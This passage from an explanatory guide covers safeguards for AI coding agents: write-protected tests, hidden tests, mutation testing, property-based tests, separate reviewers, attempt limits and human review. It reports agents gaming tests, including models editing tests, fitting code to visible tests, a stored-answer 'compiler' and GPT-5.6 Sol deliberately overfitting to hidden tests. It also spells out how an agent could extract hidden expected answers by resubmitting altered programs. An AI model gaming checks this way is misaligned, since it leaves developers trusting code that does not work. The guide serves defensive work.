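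Kenny therefore uses tests to protect behaviour that already works, and real requests to decide what to improve. In each round, the harness resets the system and runs the tests. It then sends one request that a person has written or approved, through the interface a user would use, and records any lasting effects. The agent repairs the largest problem, adds a test for it and tries the same request again. If the test system is broken, for example because it is running old code, the harness records no score. Kenny bases this method on experience and gives no measurements.

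The three positions mostly concern different kinds of work. Willison's examples have a measurable goal from the start, while Kenny describes products whose goal is still unclear. Cherny's remarks cover who writes the prompts but not how to tell whether the results are right. Osmani likes loops but warns that an agent's "done" is "a claim and not a proof". Ronacher objects to the code that unattended loops produce, even when it works.

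### Protecting the tests from the agent

An agent that can edit the tests can pass them by changing the expected results. To prevent this, the harness can make the test files read-only or restore the originals before every run.

Kenny applies the same idea to everything that affects the score. His agent can edit ordinary code freely, but for some files it can only propose changes for a person to approve. It cannot change existing tests, approved requests or scoring rules. It may add a test, but it may not change both a part of the product and how that part is measured in the same round.

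The evidence for write protection is indirect. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. Write-protecting the test files would have blocked that method, though the models might have switched to another. Write protection also doesn't stop models from fitting code to the visible tests, which was far more common than test tampering in the Qwen Team's training data.

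Protecting tests from edits adds almost no overhead, but it also preserves bad tests. If a test is wrong, or a planned change makes it obsolete, the agent needs a way to report this. Otherwise it may damage correct code to make the test pass.

### Keeping some tests hidden

Hidden tests help detect code that fits the visible tests too closely, such as the SpecBench "compiler" that looked up stored answers.

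*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a similar check in working software. Roy had seen 38 unit tests pass while the feature they covered failed completely. His system now gives a sealed set of checks to a new agent that knows nothing about how the code works, and the agent tries the product as a user would. Roy reports more than 1,094 accepted pull requests across two products, with no detected regressions, at about 38 cents each. However, he built the system himself, and his count includes only regressions that its own tests could detect. He also used several other safeguards, so the result does not show how much the sealed checks contributed.

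Hidden tests take extra work to write, and the agent can't use them while programming. They can also reject correct code, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Code with a fault that neither the visible nor the hidden tests cover will still pass.

### Why hidden tests wear out

Hidden tests become less useful when an agent receives their results and tries again. Suppose a hidden test suite rejects 90% of wrong programs. A single wrong program has a 10% chance of passing. If the agent submits ten different wrong programs, and the chances are independent, at least one will pass about 65% of the time:

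```
chance that at least one wrong program passes = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65
```

More detailed test results reveal more about the hidden tests. Suppose the hidden tests check the leap-year function on 20 years between 1900 and 2100, and the harness reports how many answers are right. The agent can reverse its answer for one year and submit the program again. If the score changes, that year is in the hidden tests, and the answer that got the higher score is right. If the score stays the same, the year is not in the tests. After an initial submission and 201 more, one for each year, the agent has the expected answer for every hidden year without working out the leap-year rule.

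An agent can overfit to hidden tests without planning to, because every revision that responds to a hidden test result fits the program a little more closely to those tests. Some agents also do this deliberately, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Feedback from hidden tests can also lead to real repairs, which may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score when Tao and colleagues gave it such feedback. But the same tests supplied both the feedback and the score, so the higher score is no longer an independent measure. A developer who wants both feedback and an independent score can use one hidden set for feedback and keep another unused until the end. Reporting only a pass or a fail and limiting the number of submissions also keep hidden tests useful for longer.

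### Planting faults to see whether the tests catch them

Mutation testing checks the test suite instead of the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests pass on a faulty copy, they probably have a gap. The mutation score is the share of detectable faults that the tests catch.

The table applies this to the correct leap-year rule, "divisible by 4 but not by 100, or divisible by 400", and the four original tests for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024.

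| Planted fault | Do the four tests catch it? | A year that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Or" becomes "and" | yes | 2024 |
| 4 becomes 2 | no | 2022 |
| 400 becomes 200 | no | 2200 |
| 100 becomes 50 | no | none |

The last change has no effect, because any year divisible by both 4 and 50 is also divisible by 100. The tests catch one of the three real faults, for a mutation score of 33%. Adding tests for 2022 and 2200 raises the score to 100%. The test for 2200 would also expose the function with a special case for 1900.

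The best evidence on planted faults comes from Mohsin and colleagues, who rewarded a model for writing tests that rejected both planted faults and real wrong patches. The model's tests became a better guide to which patches were correct, but they still caught a smaller share of real wrong patches than of familiar planted faults. A mutation score, which measures the share of planted faults that tests catch, can therefore make a test suite look better than it is.

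Mutation testing can take a lot of computing time. With 1,000 planted faults and a test suite that takes ten minutes, running the full suite once for each fault, in sequence, takes about a week. Tools can shorten this by running only the relevant tests or by using several machines.

The method also can't find requirements the program leaves out, because there is no code for them in which to plant a fault. It doesn't check whether the tests' expected results are right, either. A test that requires a wrong total will fail when a planted fault changes that total, so it will count as a good test.

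### Checking general rules on generated inputs

Property-based tests make it harder for an agent to pass by fitting its code to a few known examples. While an ordinary test checks one chosen case, a property-based test specifies a rule that should always hold, and a tool generates inputs to look for a case that breaks it.

Some rules catch errors that others miss. The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, so one rule could be that the function gives the same answer for any year and the year 400 years later. The function with a special case for 1900 breaks this rule only for the pairs 1500 and 1900, and 1900 and 2300. If the tool tries 100 random starting years between 1 and 10,000, it has only about a 2% chance of finding either pair. The original function, which checks only whether a year is divisible by 4, never breaks the rule. A better rule is that any 400 consecutive years contain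 exactly 97 leap years. Both wrong functions fail this test on the first try because they give 99 or 100.

The closest measured evidence comes from the random C programs that exposed bugs in Claude's compiler. A second compiler can supply the expected result for each program, so nobody has to work it out by hand. Regehr's *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* reports that 34 serious bugs remained after the compiler had passed GCC's "torture" tests and other tests. Regehr argues that the compiler would not have had these bugs if the agents had used the random program generators Csmith and YARPGen in their loop. This is plausible, but nobody has rerun the project to test it, and Regehr helped create Csmith.

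Human-written compilers have the same kind of bug. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 new bugs found over three years using Csmith. Every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. The failures in Claude's compiler therefore show that its test suites had gaps, but not that only an AI would make such mistakes.

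Fuzzing usually checks a weaker rule, that the program must not crash. Since the port, the Bun team has run its parsers, which read code and data files, about 100 billion times on generated inputs, leading to about 15 pull requests. Fuzzing also exposed some of the incomplete security repairs in the study by Wang and colleagues.

Generated tests take computing time and can produce long, confusing failures that someone has to simplify. They also miss anything outside the rule they check or the range of inputs they generate. For example, tests that generate only valid C programs would not have revealed the main weakness of Claude's compiler in SpecBench, which was that it accepted many invalid programs.

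### Adding a separate reviewer

An agent that checks its own work can repeat the reasoning that led to a mistake. For review, Anthropic recommends a second agent with a fresh context, which has not seen that reasoning. In the Bun port, each reviewer saw only the changed code and was told to assume it was wrong.

One bug the reviewers caught involved a library that closes connections in the background. The new code gave the library memory that Rust freed before the library had finished with it. The library would then have used that memory and freed it a second time, which can crash the program. The code compiled and looked reasonable. Sumner doesn't say how many bugs the reviewers caught in total, or compare the port with one that had no reviewers.

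Studies of separate reviewers have found mixed results. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a separate reviewer accepted far fewer wrong programs than the original agent did, but the reviewer was also a larger model. The visible tests did slightly better than the reviewer. In Bai and colleagues' study, reviewing agents let the flaw through in most of the insecure code that multi-agent systems produced, although the reviewers all ran on a weak model.

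A reviewer is more useful if it has something independent to compare the code with. Bun's reviewers had the Zig original, and Abenhaïm's agent had the frozen specification. A test that another agent wrote without seeing the patch, as in ExecCritic, can also serve as the reference. Without such a reference, a second copy of the same model may share the first one's misreading.

Review also multiplies the cost. For each agent that wrote code, the Bun workflow used two more to review it and another to apply their corrections. Osmani, quoted in The Indian Express, advises paying for extra agents only where a second opinion is worth it.

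### Limiting attempts and spending

Limits stop a loop that no longer makes progress. Anthropic suggests adding a phrase such as "stop after 5 tries" to a goal. Anthropic gives no data for that number, but five is close to the three or four repairs that produced most of the gain in Kiecker and colleagues' study.

A limit works best when the agent can't override it. When Willison gave Claude Code access to a paid hosting service, he set up a separate account with a $5 budget so the service would enforce the limit. Roy's system pauses the loop when its measures of quality get worse. Trying a small sample first, as Sumner did with his three files, also limits the damage.

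A limit on attempts makes the agent give up on some tasks it could have finished. The right limit depends on the task. Five attempts may be plenty for one failing test, but Abenhaïm's agent made more than half of its code corrections after the fifth check. A limit also doesn't catch a wrong program that passes the tests on the first attempt. If the agent reaches the limit with a bad version, the harness needs a checkpoint to return to, and starting a new conversation may work better than making more attempts in the same one.

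### Keeping people in the loop

A human reviewer can notice that the agent has solved the wrong problem or written working code that will be hard to maintain. The best evidence that this review matters is METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests.

Human review has limits too. METR's maintainers often disagreed with their own projects' past decisions. Agents can also produce code much faster than people can read it. Abenhaïm cites a literature review in which code review times rose by up to 91% when developers used AI. Roy cites a finding that 90.6% of pull requests from agents received no human review.

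Sumner could not closely check all of the more than one million new lines of Rust. He read much of the code alongside the Zig original and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani says he leaves a task entirely to agents if he has a very clear idea of when they should stop and what limits apply. He reviews the code himself for other tasks. He bases this advice on his own experience and gives no figures to support it.

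People can also review the tests instead of the code, which is often less work. In the leap-year example, someone who knows the calendar would quickly see that a test expecting 2000 to be an ordinary year is wrong. This review catches a mistaken expectation before the agent writes code to satisfy it, but it does not reveal cases nobody thought to test.
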